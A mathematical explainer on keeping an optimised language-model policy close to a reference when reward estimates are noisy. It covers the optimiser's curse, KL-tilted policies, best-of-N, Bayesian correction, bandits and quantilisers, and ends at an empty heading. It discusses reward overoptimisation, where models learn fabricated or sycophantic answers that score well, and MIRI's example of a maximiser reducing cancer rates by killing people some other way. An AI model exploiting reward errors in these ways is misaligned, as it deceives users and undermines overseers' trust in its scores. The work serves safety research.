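# Keeping an optimised policy close to a reference policy when reward estimates are noisy

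## Choosing a policy from noisy reward estimates

Many decision procedures score the available options and take the one with the highest score. When the scores contain errors, this rule favours options with overestimated scores as well as options that are good. Decision analysts have known about this problem for decades. It now also affects language model training, because developers tune models against a learned score of answer quality, and enough tuning can produce bad answers that score well.

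Developers commonly deal with this by keeping the optimised model close to a reference, usually the model from before this stage of training. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Researchers disagree about when staying close makes the answers better, whether it would be better to correct the scores first, and whether KL divergence is the right measure. Most of these questions can be analysed starting from the same small piece of mathematics.

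For a given prompt, each candidate answer y has a true reward r(y), which is how good the answer is by the standard that matters. The optimiser has access only to an estimated reward r̂(y) = r(y) + ε(y), where ε is the reward error. A policy π assigns a probability to each answer, and the optimised policy should stay close to the reference policy π0. The estimated-optimal policy always gives the answer with the highest r̂.

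In an invented example used throughout, a user asks for a summary, and the reference policy gives candidates A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0.5, and their estimated rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Only C's estimate is wrong. It is 1.5 too high, perhaps because C reads very smoothly and the score doesn't penalise a fabricated detail. The estimated-optimal policy always gives C, so its true reward is 0.5, which is half of B's but more than the reference policy's average of 0.35.

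### Where the errors come from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes the usual method, the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, a person prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)))), where r̂ is the learned score. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

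Comparisons are expensive to collect, so the data for training a reward model is limited. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested reward models trained on different numbers of comparisons, and measured the gains with a gold reward model (a stronger model that stands in for true reward). The best achievable gain in gold reward grew as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, more data keeps helping, but each equal increase in gain requires far more additional comparisons than the one before.

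Training is also partly random, and raters disagree. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, included all these sources of noise in one experiment. They trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, with either clean labels or 25 per cent label noise to imitate disagreement among annotators, and repeated every run with four random seeds.

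These errors are scattered, but others lean in one direction. Shapira and colleagues show that if raters tend to prefer answers that agree with what the user already believes, the reward model learns to favour agreement. More comparisons from the same raters will only make it learn that preference more precisely. The difference between the two kinds of error matters below because scattered errors are much less dangerous than one might expect.

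### The optimiser's curse

Even when the error in each option's estimate averages zero, the error in the highest estimate averages more than zero. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and illustrated it with three options that are all truly worth zero. An analyst estimates each one with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, then picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages about 0.85, but the option is worth nothing. The average gap rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

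The general proof takes two steps, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, lays out. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

r̂(a) − r(a) ≥ r̂(a) − r(b) ≥ r̂(b) − r(b).

The first inequality holds because b is truly at least as good as a, and the second holds because a's estimate is at least as high as b's. The right-hand side is the error in the estimate of b, a fixed option, and it averages zero. The left-hand side, which is the overestimate of the winner, therefore averages zero or more.

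The optimizer's curse tends to make the chooser expect too much from the chosen option, but that option may still be a good choice. In the example with three worthless options, the choice does no harm because no option is better than the others. When the true values are −1, 0 and 1 with the same noise, the best option has the highest estimate 73 per cent of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which replaces the original article's disappointment figure of 0.22. Even if every wrong pick were the worst option, the true value of the chosen option would average 0.46, compared with 0 for a random pick. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use a Bayesian correction to move each estimate toward what the chooser believed beforehand, and then choose the option with the highest corrected estimate.

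### The KL penalty and the tilted policy

The remedy in RLHF changes the objective instead. The KL divergence of a policy from the reference is

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y)/π0(y)],

the average, under the new policy, of the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. To put all probability on an answer that the reference gives with probability p costs log(1/p) nats, so in the example always giving C costs log 10, or 2.30 nats. The penalised objective, in the form that Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, uses, is

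J(π) = E[r̂] − β · KL(π‖π0),

where the expectation is under π and β is the penalty strength. Notation varies between papers: Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of this quantity, so a larger β in their formulas means a weaker pull.

One can find the best policy without calculus. Write r̂(y) as β · log exp(r̂(y)/β) and put everything under one logarithm:

J(π) = β · Σ π(y) · log[π0(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) / π(y)].

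The product π0(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) does not sum to one, so divide it by its sum Z = Σ π0(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β). That gives a proper policy, the tilted policy:

πβ(y) = π0(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting it back gives J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖πβ). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals πβ. The tilted policy πβ is therefore the unique optimum, and the value of J for any other policy π is lower by exactly β · KL(π‖πβ). *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this proof.

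Under the tilted policy, the ratio of two answers' probabilities, πβ(y)/πβ(y′), equals their ratio under the reference times exp((r̂(y) − r̂(y′))/β). As β goes to infinity, that factor goes to 1 and the policy approaches the reference. As β goes to 0, the factor grows without bound whenever y scores higher than y′, so all probability moves to the top-scoring answer, which gives the estimated-optimal policy. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also describes the reward-maximising policy as a limit of tilted policies. If the reference gives an answer zero probability, so does the tilted policy at every β above 0, whatever the answer's score.

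If the reference policy is uniform over K answers, the factor 1/K appears in both the numerator and the normalising constant Z, so it cancels. This leaves the softmax rule exp(r̂(y)/β) / Σ exp(r̂(y′)/β), with β as its temperature. The KL divergence then equals log K minus the policy's entropy, so penalising divergence from the uniform policy is equivalent to rewarding entropy.

For the three summaries, the formula gives the following.

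| β | Probabilities of A, B, C | Estimated reward | True reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (reference) | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 0.56 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.00, 0.05, 0.95 | 1.94 | 0.53 | 2.02 |
| toward 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.30 |

Estimated reward rises all the way down the table, but true reward peaks at 0.60 and then falls, which is overoptimisation. In this example, some pull toward the reference is better than none, though even the best tilted policy has a true reward well below the 1 that B alone would give.

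No one can sample exactly from the tilted policy of a real language model. Khalaf and colleagues explain that computing the probability of each next token would require summing over every possible continuation of the text. Reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) approach the tilted policy if they run near convergence with a flexible enough model. Researchers who want a cleaner test draw a large pool of answers from the reference policy and reweight them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses 8,192 answers per prompt.

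### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling is a simpler method that needs no training. It draws N answers independently from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward. With N = 1 it is the same as the reference policy, and a larger N optimises the estimated reward more strongly. Each answer takes about N times as much compute to generate, as Bhatnagar (2026) notes in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, which compares the two methods for image models.

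To place best-of-N on the same scale as the KL penalty one needs its divergence from the reference. Suppose that no two answers tie and that no single answer is likely. Replace each answer by its percentile u in the reference's ranking by r̂. One draw then has a uniform percentile between 0 and 1, and the highest of N draws has density N · u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average of the log of that density, log N + (N − 1) · E[log u]. Under the winner's distribution E[log u] is −1/N, which gives

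log N − (N − 1)/N.

The divergence is 1.84 nats for N = 16 and 5.91 nats for N = 1,000. It grows only logarithmically with the number of draws.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. Its counterexample has two equally likely answers. Best-of-N gives the better one with probability 1 − 1/2^N, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when every answer is improbable and N is small enough that the same answer rarely comes up twice. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gave a second proof of the bound and showed that it is exact when there are infinitely many possible answers and their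 rewards vary continuously without ties. Long answers from a language model come close to this condition, but for a yes-or-no question, a plot that uses the formula overstates how far the policy has moved.

### When more optimisation raises true reward

The table above has a turning point, and a short calculation locates it. Write λ for 1/β, so that a larger λ means a weaker pull and harder optimisation. The log-probability of an answer under the tilted policy is log π0(y) + λ · r̂(y) − log Z. Its derivative in λ is r̂(y) minus the current average of r̂, because the derivative of log Z is that average. An answer therefore gains probability at a rate set by how far its estimate exceeds the average. Multiply by r(y), average over answers, and the result is

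d E[r] / dλ = Cov(r, r̂),

with both the expectation and the covariance under the current tilted policy. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, states the same identity. Put r̂ in place of r and the rate becomes the variance of r̂, which cannot be negative. Estimated reward never falls as optimisation gets harder, so the score that the optimiser sees gives no warning.

For a small step away from the reference policy, true reward rises if estimated and true reward are positively correlated under the reference, and falls if they are negatively correlated. The same rule applies to each further step, with the correlation taken under the new policy. Overoptimisation starts where the covariance turns negative. In the example, the covariance is +0.225 under the reference and exactly zero at probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, where true reward peaks in the table.

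Since r̂ = r + ε, the covariance of r and r̂ is Var(r) + Cov(r, ε). Var(r) is never negative, so true reward can fall only if the errors, however large, tend to be more positive on worse answers. This tendency must be strong enough to outweigh Var(r), measured over the answers that the policy still gives.

The identity still holds if r is replaced by any other property of an answer. Shapira and colleagues apply it to sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. They give an exact version for steps of any size, in which the change from the reference equals the covariance, under the reference, between the property and exp(r̂/β), divided by Z. They also prove a counterpart for best-of-N, in which the answer's percentile raised to the power N − 1 replaces the exponential. As optimisation gets stronger, both weights concentrate on the highest-scoring answers. A few rare answers with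 extreme scores can therefore reverse the sign of the effect, so a favourable correlation under the reference does not guarantee a favourable effect far from it.

Khalaf and colleagues use the same condition, a covariance of zero, to locate the peak of true reward for soft best-of-N, which draws N answers and then chooses among them by softmax. They say that as optimisation gets stronger, true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They also state a theorem that it changes direction at most once for any bounded true reward. This is too strong, because if the tilt concentrates nearly all the probability on each of four answers in turn, with true rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1, true reward rises, falls and rises again. Where there is a single peak, finding it requires some measurements of true reward or a trusted substitute, because the estimates' covariance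 with r cannot be computed from the estimates alone. Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method therefore needs a one-time sample of true scores, perhaps from a reward model too expensive for everyday use.

### A worked calculation with independent Gaussian errors

Suppose, for illustration, that over the reference policy's answers, the quality r and the error ε are independent, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate r̂ = r + ε then has variance 2, half from quality and half from error.

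The tilt multiplies probabilities by exp(λr̂) = exp(λr) · exp(λε), so r and ε stay independent. Each factor moves the mean of its standard normal variable from 0 to λ and leaves the variance unchanged. Mean true reward and mean error therefore each rise by λ, and mean estimated reward rises by 2λ. The KL divergence is λ · 2λ − log Z, which equals λ² because log Z = λ².

At a KL of 8 nats, λ is √8, or 2.83, which corresponds to a β of about 0.35. The estimated gain is 5.66 and the true gain is 2.83. Mroueh's general bound states that if the estimated reward has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², no policy can gain more than √(2σ² · KL) in estimated reward. With σ² = 2 and a KL of 8 nats, the bound is √32, or 5.66, so the tilted policy reaches it. Best-of-N needs about 8,100 draws to reach the same KL and does slightly worse, with an estimated gain of about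 5.4 and a true gain of about 2.7.

The optimiser's curse is fully present here, since the estimated gain is twice the true gain. Yet true reward keeps rising with λ, because the covariance between r and r̂ is 1 at every λ. Noise makes the rise slower: at the same 8 nats, the gain would be 4.00 with perfect estimates and 2.00 with an error variance of 3 instead of 1. But ordinary noise of this kind does not produce overoptimisation. If true reward is all that matters, every positive β in this example gives up some of it.

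This holds on average, not for each prompt. With only a few answers, a mediocre one can get the top score by chance, as with the three summaries. If the draws for every answer are independent and normal, as before, the true gain averaged over many such prompts is still half the estimated gain at any β.

The calculation's result depends heavily on its assumptions, including that every answer's reward estimate is equally noisy. Real comparison data can cover some answers much more thinly than others. If the worse answers also have noisier scores, they crowd the top of the ranking, and true reward can start to fall as optimisation continues. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) reports that a reward fitted by maximum likelihood to a finite number of comparisons already leads to overoptimisation, which need not contradict the calculation if the noise is unequal in this way. The calculation also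 assumes normally distributed error, which fails if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are more common than any exponential decay allows. Defending the KL penalty on grounds of true reward requires identifying some such departure, because the penalty has nothing to correct when the noise is Gaussian, independent and equal across answers.

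## The case for taking the best corrected estimate

A chooser who distrusts the scores can correct them instead of constraining the policy. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction combines a prior distribution for the true rewards with a distribution for the estimates given the true rewards. It gives each option y a corrected estimate, c(y) = E[r(y) | r̂], which is the expected true reward given all the estimates.

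If the prior and the noise model are right, taking the option with the highest c(y) maximises expected true reward. Given the estimates, a policy π that uses no other information has an expected true reward of Σ π(y) · c(y). This is a weighted average of the corrected estimates, so no softmax, penalty or other randomised rule can make it exceed the largest one.

The correction also removes the average disappointment. Raw estimates may be unbiased for given true rewards, but the chooser knows the estimates and not the true rewards, so the right average is conditional on the estimates, as Smith and Winkler point out. Given the estimates, the winner is fixed, and its expected true reward is its corrected estimate.

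### The correction for normal errors

Suppose that before scoring, an answer's true reward is normal with mean m and standard deviation (SD) τ, and that the estimate adds independent normal noise with SD σ. By Bayes' rule, the density of r given r̂ is proportional to

exp(−(r − m)²/2τ²) · exp(−(r̂ − r)²/2σ²).

The exponent is quadratic in r, so the posterior is also normal, and its mean is the value of r at which the exponent peaks. At the peak, (r − m)/τ² = (r̂ − r)/σ². Solving for r gives

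c = m + w · (r̂ − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The weight w is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences in reward. When scores are precise, w is close to 1 and the correction hardly changes the estimate, but when they are very noisy, w is close to 0 and the corrected estimate stays near the prior mean.

Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, start from this formula to correct the results of controlled experiments at Meta, where teams launch the product changes with the best measured effects. They add that the posterior needs no further adjustment for launching only the winners if each experiment tests a different change, but needs one if a team tests the same change many times and keeps only the good results.

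### Why equal noise leaves the choice unchanged

If all answers have the same prior and independent noise of the same size, they also have the same w. The corrected estimate then increases linearly with the raw estimate, so the correction doesn't change the ranking. The estimated-optimal policy therefore already picks the answer with the best corrected estimate, and any pull toward the uniform policy moves probability to answers with lower corrected estimates.

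For example, suppose the prior mean is 5 and the prior and the noise both have an SD of 3, so that w is one half. Raw estimates of 12, 10 and 5 correct to 8.5, 7.5 and 5. Always choosing the top answer gives an expected true reward of 8.5, compared with 8.2 for a softmax over the raw estimates with β = 2 and 7.0 for a uniform choice. Someone who took the estimate of 12 at face value would overestimate the true reward by 3.5 on average, but could not have chosen a better answer with the same information.

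The covariance identity from the previous section, with c in place of r, shows that expected true reward rises with λ = 1/β at the rate Cov(c, r̂), which here is w · Var(r̂). This rate is positive as long as the policy gives probability to answers with different scores, so every increase in the pull toward uniform lowers expected true reward.

The prior does not have to be normal. With any common prior p(r) and normal noise, the density of r given r̂ is proportional to p(r) · exp(−r²/2σ²) · exp(r · r̂/σ²). This has the same form as a tilted policy, with r in place of the score and r̂/σ² in place of λ. By the same identity, c rises with r̂ at the rate Var(r | r̂)/σ², which is positive unless r̂ determines r exactly. A higher estimate therefore means a higher expected true reward for any such prior.

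The curse is therefore a problem with the estimate, not the decision, as *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Columbia University's statistics blog, also stresses. In Smith and Winkler's three-option simulations, the disappointment is largest when the options' true values are close together, which is also when a wrong pick loses the least value. It averages 0.84 when the true values are 0.2 apart and 0.21 when they are 2 apart.

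The example of the three summaries fixed the errors in advance, so it isn't a counterexample. Someone who sees only the scores, and has no reason to think C's score is noisier than the others, can't distinguish that case from the many in which the top-scoring summary really is the best. The example's reference policy was also not uniform, and a reference policy that carries real information about quality raises a separate question.

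### When the noise is unequal

Correcting the estimates can change their order when some are noisier than others. With the same prior mean of 5 and SD of 3, an answer with an estimate of 10 and a noise SD of 1 has w = 9/10 and a corrected estimate of 9.5. A second answer with an estimate of 12 and a noise SD of 6 has w = 9/45 and a corrected estimate of only 6.4. Choosing the second answer for its higher raw score would lower the expected true reward by 3.1. Its raw score would have to exceed 27.5 for it to have the higher corrected estimate.

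A KL penalty toward the uniform policy can't make this correction. The tilted policy is proportional to exp(r̂/β), so at any finite β the answer scored 12 stays more likely than the answer scored 10. The penalty does reduce the loss, since always choosing the 12 yields 6.4 and a softmax with β = 4 yields about 7.6. A stronger penalty can at best bring the policy to an even split, which yields 7.95, still well below the 9.5 from always choosing the 10.

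A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a summary of Smith and Winkler's method, gives an example with more options. Ten boxes hold gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One box has a reliable label of 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest is 60. Taking the box marked 60 yields 45 coins, while taking the reliable box yields 50. Pulling the policy toward uniform, however strongly, yields about 45.5 at best, because most of the probability still falls on boxes that hold 45.

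The correction can raise an estimate as well as lower it, so it is not a form of caution. Moon (2025), in *Optimal Policy Choices Under Uncertainty*, studies a risk-neutral government planner who must compare spending programmes whose benefits are measured with different precision. Noise matters only because it changes what the planner should believe, so a noisy estimate below the prior mean moves up. In the example above, an estimate of 1 corrects to 1.4 if the noise SD is 1 and to 4.2 if it is 6. A penalty that subtracts something for uncertainty would lower the estimate in both cases.

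A pull toward uniform can raise expected true reward only if a higher raw score does not always mean a higher expected true reward. No pull of any strength can help if the top-scoring answer also has the highest corrected estimate. If it doesn't, the effect of a slight pull depends on the runner-up by raw score, because the runner-up receives almost all the probability that first leaves the top answer as β rises from zero. A slight pull therefore helps if the runner-up has a higher corrected estimate than the top answer, and hurts if it has a lower one.

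The highest score can be a poor guide even when no answer is known to be noisier than another. The answers may have different priors, for instance because some come from a source with a good record. Or the noise may follow the same distribution for every answer but occasionally be huge. Suppose that true rewards have mean 0 and SD 1, and that the noise has an SD of 1 nine times in ten and an SD of 10 otherwise. An estimate of 3 then corrects to about 1.3, but an estimate of 10 corrects to about 0.1, because a score that high almost certainly comes from one of the huge errors.

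### The dispute over argmax and softmax

"Argmax" means taking the single option with the highest score. Gavin Leech and Jan Kulveit (2022) argue against it in *We can do better than argmax*, an essay about effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. They recommend that the movement spread its resources over causes by softmax, starting at a high temperature, which corresponds to a strong pull toward a uniform allocation, and lowering the temperature as it learns more.

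Proponents of softmax mainly object that argmax crowds everyone into one cause, leaves the others unexplored, and leads to costly switching when the top two are close and the estimates change slightly. They also cite the optimiser's curse. They argue that the top option can be overestimated by more than a standard deviation, which will often reorder the top few, and that softmax at least keeps the true best from being neglected.

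In the discussion under the essay, one reader challenged this last argument, replying that the curse is a reason to think less of one's best guess, not to support several causes. An author agreed. The equal-noise proof supports the reader's view. Under unequal noise the essay is partly right, because spreading support does limit the damage from a bad ranking, but correcting the ranking limits it further.

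The essay's other arguments change the problem. If each extra person in a cause achieves less than the one before, the best allocation is spread out even when everyone knows the true values. If trying an option teaches something useful for later, its score should include the value of that lesson. Leech and Kulveit themselves allow for an "enlightened argmax" that takes all of this into account by maximising over whole allocations or decision procedures. They argue for softmax on the grounds that people can't compute that maximum well. This is a reasonable practical argument, but it doesn't show that softmax approximates the maximum closely, and another reader complained that the essay barely compares the two. Softmax also needs a temperature. Doubling every score without changing the temperature changes the allocation, even though the options are the same.

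Another reader offered a better defence of softmax, for choices that repeat many times with rewards set by an adversary. The adversary can exploit a rule that always takes the option with the best record so far, because the rule's next move is predictable. Adding an entropy bonus to that rule turns it into softmax, which has a proven guarantee in this setting. The proof doesn't apply to a single choice among fixed estimates whose errors are independent of the chooser.

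### Many options and repeated choices

In the bandit problem, a chooser faces no adversary and picks one of K options, called arms, in each of T rounds, seeing a noisy reward only for the arm it picked. Its regret is the total reward it loses by not always picking the best arm. An early pick can improve later ones by giving information about an arm, so the one-shot proof doesn't carry over directly. *We can do better than argmax* doesn't mention the Gittins index, a score for each arm that includes the value of this information, but one of its authors later wrote that it should have. Choosing the arm with the highest index is optimal in a standard version of the problem with independent arms, and the author called softmax suboptimal by comparison.

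Softmax can still come close. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) analyses a rule that tries every arm once and then picks arm i with probability proportional to exp(η · average reward of i), where η grows over time. This is the tilted policy with a uniform reference and a shrinking penalty strength of 1/η. Each reward is a success or a failure, and each arm has its own success rate. The key assumption is that good arms are plentiful, meaning that for small ε, the share of arms with a success rate within ε of 1 is roughly proportional to ε.

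With K arms and T rounds, the softmax rule's expected regret is provably at most of order K + T/K, up to logarithmic factors. The K term comes mainly from trying each arm once, and the T/K term comes from choosing arms that fall short of perfect by about 1/K. When K is near √T, the total is of order √T. The greedy rule, which always picks the arm with the best average so far, has the same bound, so the result shows that softmax has low regret in this setting but not that it outperforms the greedy rule.

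The proof bounds the probability that softmax gives to bad arms. Suppose r arms have averages of at least s. An arm whose average is lower than s by Δ then gets a probability of at most exp(−η · Δ)/r, because it shares the total probability with those r arms. When good arms are plentiful, r grows with K. An arm within δ of perfect also has at least a one in five chance that its average never falls below 1 − 2δ, so many good arms keep high averages throughout. When softmax doesn't pick the current leader, it therefore mostly picks another arm that is nearly as good. If η also grows like log(t)/δ, the total probability given to clearly bad arms stays small.

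With few arms, this protection is gone. Overman and Bayati cite a 2017 result by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues that any softmax schedule whose temperature only moves in one direction can have regret proportional to T. If the temperature falls too fast, the rule abandons a good arm that had an unlucky start, and there may be no other good arm to replace it. If it falls too slowly, the rule keeps picking bad arms. The 2017 remedy gives each arm its own temperature based on how often the rule has tried it, so the rule again takes the size of the noise into account.

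In Overman and Bayati's simulations, the performance of greedy choice and softmax depends heavily on the number of arms. With 20 arms and 50,000 rounds, greedy choice has an average regret of 1,056 and softmax 604, because softmax sometimes returns to arms that greedy choice abandoned after one failure. Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible success rate for each arm from its posterior and picks the highest, has a regret of only 102. Over the same number of rounds, greedy choice and softmax match Thompson sampling by 100 arms. When good arms become rarer, greedy regret over 5,000 rounds rises about ninefold with 50 arms, from 43 to 389, but only about 2.3-fold with 400 arms, from 266 to 613.

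They also tested rules that score arms by their posterior means, which are corrected estimates in the sense used here. With 2,000 arms, 50,000 rounds and an accurate prior, greedy choice on posterior means has a regret of 156 and softmax on posterior means has 77. Softmax on raw averages with a KL anchor toward arms that the prior favours has 1,031. Most of the anchored rule's extra regret comes from having to try all 2,000 arms once, which adds about 1,000, rather than from using an anchor instead of a correction. The rules based on posterior means skip that step. Softmax beats greedy choice on the same posterior means because some exploration in a bandit problem improves later choices enough to make up for the reward it gives up, so this result doesn't contradict the one-shot proof.

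Overman and Bayati suggest that a similar mechanism may help language models train on rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. A model that already produces correct answers fairly often would correspond to a bandit with plentiful good arms. They call this a structural analogy and say their result is far from a model of real training. The analogy is weaker still for a learned reward model, because trying an arm repeatedly averages out its noise, while a fixed reward model makes the same error each time it scores the same answer.

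### Where the prior and the noise sizes come from

The main objection to this approach is that the correction needs a prior and a noise size for every option, and the chooser may know neither. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* raises this objection and worries that the correction could hide old mistakes. In the two-answer example, a chooser who wrongly thinks that the score of 12 is as precise as the score of 10 corrects it to 11.3 and picks it, for a true expected reward of 6.4, compared with 7.95 from the crude even split. The proof that softmax never beats the best corrected estimate applies only when the correction is right.

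Empirical Bayes methods address half of the objection by estimating the prior from the data. If the noise is independent of the true values, the variance of the estimates is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the noise. Estimates with a variance of 18 and a known noise variance of 9 therefore imply a prior variance of 9. Moon uses this subtraction to set the scale of the prior separately for each type of programme, then fits the prior's shape without assuming that it is normal. She proves that expected welfare under the resulting rule approaches what a planner who knew the true prior would achieve, including in cases where welfare under the raw estimates does not. Mudd and colleagues estimate the prior variance by choosing the value that makes the results of a collection of past experiments most likely.

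Both methods assume the noise sizes are known. That is reasonable for a survey or a controlled experiment, where sampling theory supplies a standard error, although Moon leaves the case of estimated noise variances to future work. A reward model usually returns a score without a standard error. Retraining it with different random seeds reveals some of the random error, but not a bias that every retrained copy shares, such as a preference for agreeable answers. Differences in agreeableness would then still be counted as differences in quality after the subtraction.

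Extreme scores are even harder to correct. Mudd and colleagues worry that a prior fitted to ordinary experiments will shrink a rare, truly large effect too much, so they let the prior widen for estimates far from zero. When the prior and noise variances are both 1, their method corrects an estimate of 10 only to about 9.6. In the earlier example with occasional huge errors, the same estimate was corrected to about 0.1. Their choice makes sense if breakthroughs are more common than huge measurement errors, but it would be badly wrong for a reward model where huge errors are more common. We can't tell which is more common from the scores alone, because a large true reward and a large error produce the same high score. Telling them apart requires independent measurements of true reward, especially for the highest-scoring answers.

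## The case for staying close to the reference policy

Even without measuring the noise in the reward estimates, we can limit the damage it does by not letting the optimised policy make any answer much more likely than the reference policy does. This requires no prior or noise sizes and works for any pattern of errors, including unforeseen ones, provided the reference policy itself does little harm.

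### A cap on harm

Let h(y) be the harm that answer y does, on any scale where harm is never negative. The tilted policy multiplies the reference probability of y by exp(r̂(y)/β)/Z. If every estimated reward lies between 0 and R, the numerator is at most exp(R/β). Z is at least 1, because it is an average of factors that are all at least 1. So no answer becomes more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it was under the reference. Multiplying by h(y) and summing over answers gives

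E[h] under πβ ≤ exp(R/β) · E[h] under π0.

With R = 1 and β = 0.5, the cap is 7.4. If the reference policy gives a disastrous answer to one prompt in a million, the tilted policy does so for at most about one in 135,000, even if every disastrous answer gets the top estimated score. A chooser who corrects the scores with a wrong noise model and picks the highest has no comparable protection, because that answer may be one the reference policy would almost never give.

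The cap is only useful if R/β is small. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) clip the scores of one of their reward models to between −20 and 20. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the tilted policy, so R is the width of that range, 40. With β = 1 the cap would be about 2 × 10^17, and a cap of 10 would need a β of about 17. The cap also limits harm only to a multiple of the reference's own rate. If 5 per cent of the reference's answers are harmful, a cap of 10 allows up to 50 per cent, and a cap of 20 or more allows 100 per cent.

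### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a policy around this kind of cap. Her q-quantiliser ranks answers by estimated reward, keeps the top-ranked answers that make up a fraction q of the reference policy's probability, and samples from them in proportion to that probability. Each answer it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as under the reference, except perhaps one at the cut-off that it keeps only in part. Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the reference's. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, puts the limit at 10 times for a quantiliser that samples from the top 10 per cent and 100 times for the top 1 per cent.

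MIRI gives the example of a system that has to reduce cancer rates. A maximiser might do so by making people die of some other illness first. If the reference policy models what people would do, that plan is extremely rare under the policy, so a quantiliser is unlikely to choose it however well it scores.

No policy that caps each answer at 1/q times its reference probability has a higher average estimated reward than the quantiliser. The quantiliser assigns the top-scoring answer the most probability the cap allows, then does the same for the next, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1, which maximises average estimated reward under the cap.

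Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee in terms of true reward. Suppose that the reward error averages at most k under the reference, and that the estimate never undervalues an answer by more than c. Then ε + c is never negative, so it can be treated as a harm, and its average under the quantiliser is at most (k + c)/q. Rearranging gives

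E[r] ≥ E[r̂] − k/q − c · (1 − q)/q,

with both expectations under the quantiliser.

For the three summaries, k is 0.15 and c is 0. A quantiliser with q = 0.4 gives B a probability of 0.75 and C a probability of 0.25. Its estimated reward is 1.25, so its guaranteed reward is 1.25 − 0.375 = 0.875. Its true reward is also 0.875, because all the error is on C and the quantiliser gives C the highest probability allowed. A tilted policy with β = 1.44 also gives C a probability of 0.25, but it splits the rest equally between A and B, so its true reward is only 0.50. The best tilted policy at any β reached 0.60. This comparison favours the quantiliser because q = 0.4 is its best value. At q = 0.1, it always gives C.

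### How the two caps compare

The two formulas give the same protection when 1/q = exp(R/β), but they produce different amounts of optimisation. Suppose R is 1 and the reference policy's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Promised cap | q | Quantiliser's average score | β | Tilted policy's average score | Tilted policy's largest actual increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 2.6 times |
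| 100 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 4.7 times |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.9995 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 6.9 times |

The tilted policy stays far below its guaranteed cap here because Z is well above 1. The largest factor by which any answer's probability actually increases is exp(R/β)/Z, and scoring samples from the reference policy gives an estimate of Z. If we use this factor instead of the cap, β can fall to 0.1 before any answer becomes 10 times as likely, and the average score rises to 0.90. The quantiliser with the same limit reaches 0.95, so the tilted policy falls short of the maximum score by twice as much.

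Best-of-N also caps an answer's probability at N times its reference probability, because an answer can win only if it is among the N draws. In this example, best-of-10 averages 0.91, between the other two.

The crude cap is nearly exact in the case that matters most for safety, where almost all the reference policy's answers score 0 and a single exploit with a reference probability of one in a million scores 1. Z is then close to 1, so a tilted policy with β = 0.22 makes the exploit almost 100 times as likely, about the same increase as a quantiliser with q = 0.01 gives.

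The forum post *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* treats the tilted policy and the quantiliser as results of the same kind of penalty, on Rényi divergence, a family of distances between distributions indexed by an order. Penalising the divergence of order 1, which is KL, produces the tilted policy. At infinite order, the divergence is the log of the largest probability ratio, and penalising it produces a quantiliser. Choosing between them therefore means deciding how heavily to penalise the largest ratios compared with the average one.

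### When the quantiliser's guarantee fails

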